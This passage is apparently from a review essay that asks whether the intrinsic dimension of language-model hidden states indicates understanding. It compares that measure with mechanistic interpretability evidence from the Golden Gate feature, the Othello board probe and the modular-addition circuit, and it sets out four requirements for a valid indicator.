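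- Other documents can serve as neighbours, as in the method of Yin and colleagues for detecting false answers. The estimate then depends on which documents the researcher adds, and in later tests the method did little better than guessing.
- The researcher can write many variants of the contract. Paraphrases would show how the model responds to wording, and changes to the terms would show how it responds to content. A model that understood the contract should presumably respond more to the content, but the size of the two responses would show this more directly than their dimension.

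Wilkenfeld treats understanding as a relation between a person, an object and a context. An ID estimate is computed for a layer and a set of texts, so even a perfect correlation between ID and ability across models would not show whether a model understood a given sentence.

### What supports the ID peak as a marker

The peak is still worth studying because it develops during training and recurs across models, and tests by Osman and colleagues showed that vocabulary alone cannot have produced it.

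The peak's position has also helped predict results on other texts. Cheng and colleagues located the peak using general texts, and the same layers were the first to transfer well to film reviews and online comments. In *Tracing the complexity profiles*, the peak on ordinary passages was roughly where most of the models began to separate coordinated from subordinated sentences. In both cases the researchers located the peak on other texts, so they could not have chosen the layers to suit the results.

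Kim's distilled models did better when their layer widths followed a profile based on principal components, so a related measure has practical value too. Together, these findings support using the ID profile, alongside probes and information imbalance, to choose which layers to examine. This is a much weaker claim than saying the profile indicates understanding. A peak can show where to look for an analysis of grammar, but not whether that analysis is correct.

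### Looking for mechanisms instead

Beckmann and Queloz look for understanding in specific parts of a model. They distinguish three kinds, each with its own kind of evidence:

| Kind of understanding | What the model has to contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | a feature that unites many descriptions of one thing | the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet |
| State of the world | connections between features that match the facts | the board in a model trained on Othello games |
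| Principled | a compact circuit that replaces memorised facts | addition on a circle |

The bridge feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in different languages and to pictures of it, and it reached its strongest values only when the bridge was present. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes, which a correlation alone could not show.

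The Othello model was trained only on lists of moves, but probes could read the state of all 64 squares from its hidden states. When researchers changed the hidden states to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal only in that position. Researchers could therefore test what the representation contained, how accurate it was and how it affected behaviour. An ID estimate for the same layer would have given one number, with no way to tell whether it reflected the board.

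The circuit for addition is closest to Wilkenfeld's idea of compression. A small network learned to add numbers modulo 113, where sums start again from 0 after 112. It first memorised the examples and later developed a general method, which represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. To make the answer precise, it does this on five circles at once, with a different angle between consecutive numbers on each circle.

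TwoNN would fail to measure this successful compression. In an idealised version of the circuit, the 113 possible answers are evenly spaced, so the estimate goes to infinity, as it did for the evenly spaced helix. A real network would deviate slightly from even spacing, and the estimate would depend largely on those deviations. Ruppik and colleagues saw local dimension fall when similar networks began to generalise, which suggests that changes over time may be more informative than the value itself.

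The search for mechanisms also has weaknesses, because finding a good circuit does not prove that the model relies on it for a given answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel and vary in quality. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 combines one mechanism that estimates the sum with others that work out its final digits. In experiments on logical arguments, researchers found a circuit that correctly follows an argument's form, but mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the argument's content can overwhelm it. Much of the clearest evidence also comes from small networks that perform one task.

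A measure of the whole layer includes every mechanism, but it adds together the variation from rules, memorised facts and shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz describe an approach by Merullo and colleagues that separates them. It measures how much the average error grows when the weights change slightly. Changing weights that matter for many different inputs increases the error a lot, while changing weights that store one particular passage hardly increases it. Removing the weights with little average effect suppressed word-for-word recitation but largely preserved logical reasoning. This is a broad measure, like ID, but the researchers knew in advance which weights to remove, and they could observe what the model lost.

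### Four requirements for an indicator

To use intrinsic dimension as an indicator of understanding, researchers would have to state before collecting the data whether understanding should raise or lower the estimate. They would also have to specify in advance the kind of point cloud, the estimator, the neighbourhood scale, how they will choose the layer, and which result would count against their claim. If high estimates indicate success in some settings and low estimates do in others, they would need a rule for telling the settings apart that does not depend on the result.

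The control texts should match in surprisal as well as in length and final words. The control models should include some that succeed without understanding, such as a network that has memorised random labels. An indicator that gives this network a good score is measuring something other than understanding.

The ID estimate also has to predict something that surprisal does not. To test this, researchers could predict models' scores on new tests of meaning from surprisal alone, then check whether adding the ID estimate improves the prediction. With five models and surprisal as the only control, the remaining correlation between the ID estimate and the score would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant. Researchers would need about 30 independently trained models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5.

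The last requirement is an intervention, which Cheng and colleagues also call for. A simple first experiment would add random variation to a layer in directions that later layers hardly use. This should raise the ID estimate while leaving the model's answers almost unchanged, which would confirm that a higher estimate alone does not improve the answers. A harder and more important experiment would change the dimension of the variation in directions that the model does use, without removing the information they carry.

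The studies that come closest meet only some of these requirements:

| Study | Sign fixed in advance | Main controls | Tested beyond surprisal | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | no | shuffled text and shuffled probe labels | no | none |
| *Tracing the complexity profiles* | yes, with one reversal explained afterwards | sentence length and most words | no | removed whole layers |
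| *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* | yes, by an earlier study | random features with high dimension | yes | trained a layer to predict brain activity, which also changed its content |

The brain alignment study comes closest to showing that dimension can indicate understanding, but it tests whether a model's hidden states can predict activity in a listener's brain. The brain also responds to sounds, familiar words and surprise, so even a good match is only an indirect sign of understanding.
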